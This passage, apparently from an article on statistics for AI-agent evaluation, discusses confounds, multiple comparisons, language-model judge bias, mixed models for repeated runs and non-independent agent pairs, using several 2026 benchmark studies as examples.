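Giving failed runs an arbitrary score can mix up two abilities. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested whether forecasting agents do better if they keep a running summary of their beliefs. Agents using one language model submitted forecasts for 82.4% of market questions with the summary but only 6.2% without it. Failed runs without the summary received a default forecast of 50%, while those with it kept their latest estimate. Murphy excluded these results because they confounded forecast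 quality with recovery from failed submissions.

### Four finance agents under a time limit

*FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) compared Microsoft's own finance agent with three general-purpose systems on 251 questions. A language model scored the answers on up to eight qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. For each quality, the researchers fitted a linear mixed model with effects for system, task type and their interaction, and a random effect for each question. Microsoft's agent had the highest accuracy, at 0.77, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.67, Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.56 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.40.

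A random question effect implies compound symmetry, which could distort some comparisons because the two Claude models are probably more alike than either is to Microsoft's agent. Comparing Microsoft's agent with three others on eight qualities takes 24 tests, which would produce about one false positive on average if the systems were equally good. Pauli and colleagues did not correct for this and cite Demšar in support, although Demšar warns against running many tests without correction. The largest differences would remain significant after a correction, but the borderline ones might not.

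Arawjo also warns that tests on raw scores from a language-model judge can produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people. If the judge slightly prefers one system's style, adding questions doesn't remove that bias and makes it more likely to produce a statistically significant result. Arawjo recommends having people score some of the answers and using those scores to correct the judge's.

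The systems had 60 seconds for most questions, the same limit as Microsoft's agent. Pauli and colleagues report that this limit reversed the order of the two Claude models. Opus's accuracy fell to 0.27, below Haiku's 0.40, but was higher with 300 seconds. However, their main results list Opus at 0.56 under the 60-second limit, and if that figure is right, there was no reversal. The longer runs also used a higher reasoning setting, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of time. It still suggests that general-purpose systems would have scored higher with a looser limit, so the ranking is specific to users who need quick answers.

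### Repeated runs in one environment

Language-model agents often behave differently when they repeat exactly the same task. Repeated runs measure this inconsistency, but the environment remains the unit of replication. With several runs per agent and map, the model of each score becomes

score = overall mean + agent + map + agent × map + run

The last two terms are random. They are the interaction between agent and map, with variance ω², and the variation between runs of the same agent on the same map, with variance τ². With r runs per agent and map, the mean square within cells estimates τ², and the mean square for the interaction estimates τ² + rω². If these mean squares are 4 and 24 with five runs, the estimate of ω² is (24 − 4)/5 = 4.

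An agent's average over r runs on one map then has a variance of 4 + 4/r around the value predicted from its overall mean and the map's difficulty. This variance falls from 8 with one run to 4.8 with five, but only to 4.04 with a hundred, because the remaining 4 can be averaged out only by adding new maps.

To separate the two sources, a mixed model needs a random effect for each map and another for each combination of agent and map. Without the second effect, the model treats repeated runs as nearly independent evidence about the agents. In this example, with two equally good agents and five runs per agent on each of many maps, omitting that effect would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 32%.

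The same problem may affect *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared the comments of AI and human reviewers on scientific papers. For one comparison of factual correctness, a paired analysis with one average per paper gave p = 0.046, while a logistic mixed model of individual comments gave p < 0.001. The paper attributes the difference to the mixed model's greater power. But the model's only random effect was for the reviewed paper, so it assumed that the gap between reviewers was the same on every paper. If the gap varies, the smaller p-value overstates the evidence, and the paired result is safer.

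Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied how much one agent's results vary on a single task. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the outcome was the program's AUC, the probability that it ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. The researchers ran each of three agents with two language models, 52 times per combination. Among runs that followed the rules, the typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, which was larger than the difference of 0.0095 between the highest and lowest combination means. When they compared two agents on the same model, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws of three runs each. Detecting the largest differences observed between agents on one model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

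These runs shared no random draws, so they could not be paired, and an analysis that treats them as independent is appropriate, as with the real minefield. The conclusions apply only to this task. The ranking of the agents changed with the language model, and when the researchers tested the finished programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained.

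Benchmarks with many tasks need fewer runs of each. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe a study by Bjarnason and colleagues that ran six agent configurations ten times at each of two settings on 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. A configuration's success rate still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten runs. Detecting a two-point improvement would take about nine runs per task, and a one-point improvement about 36. Statistical models can reduce the number of runs needed by sharing information between tasks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) modeled how success probabilities vary across tasks and, with five trials per task, came close to the results of 80.

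### When the agents are a sample too

The analyses so far treat the agents as fixed, because the experimenter wants to know about those particular agents. Some studies instead use a leaderboard to draw conclusions about agents in general, such as how often two agents are practically tied. The agents are then a sample, and their number limits precision, just as the number of environments does elsewhere.

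Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, examined 134 agent configurations that had attempted the same 500 programming tasks. They form 8,911 pairs, and in 15.9% of these the two success rates were within five percentage points of each other. The pairs are not independent, because each configuration appears in 133 of them. Methods that account for this gave 95% confidence intervals 2.35 to 2.86 times as wide as the interval of 15.2% to 16.7% calculated by treating the pairs as independent.

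Huang also calculated how often such intervals contain the true value in a simple model where the answer is known. The target was 95%:

| Agents | Pairs | Pairs treated as independent | Shared agents taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 30.7% | 92.8% |
| 80 | 3,160 | 22.0% | 93.2% |
| 160 | 12,720 | 15.7% | 94.0% |

Adding agents makes the naive interval worse, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents.

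The right interval depends on what the experimenter wants to generalise to. The figure of 15.9% is exact for the 134 configurations on these 500 tasks, so it needs no interval. Huang resampled the tasks to generalise to new tasks with the same configurations, and got an interval 2.1 percentage points wide. Resampling the configurations, to generalise to new configurations on the same tasks, gave a width of 4.4 points. Resampling both configurations and groups of related tasks gave 4.8 points.
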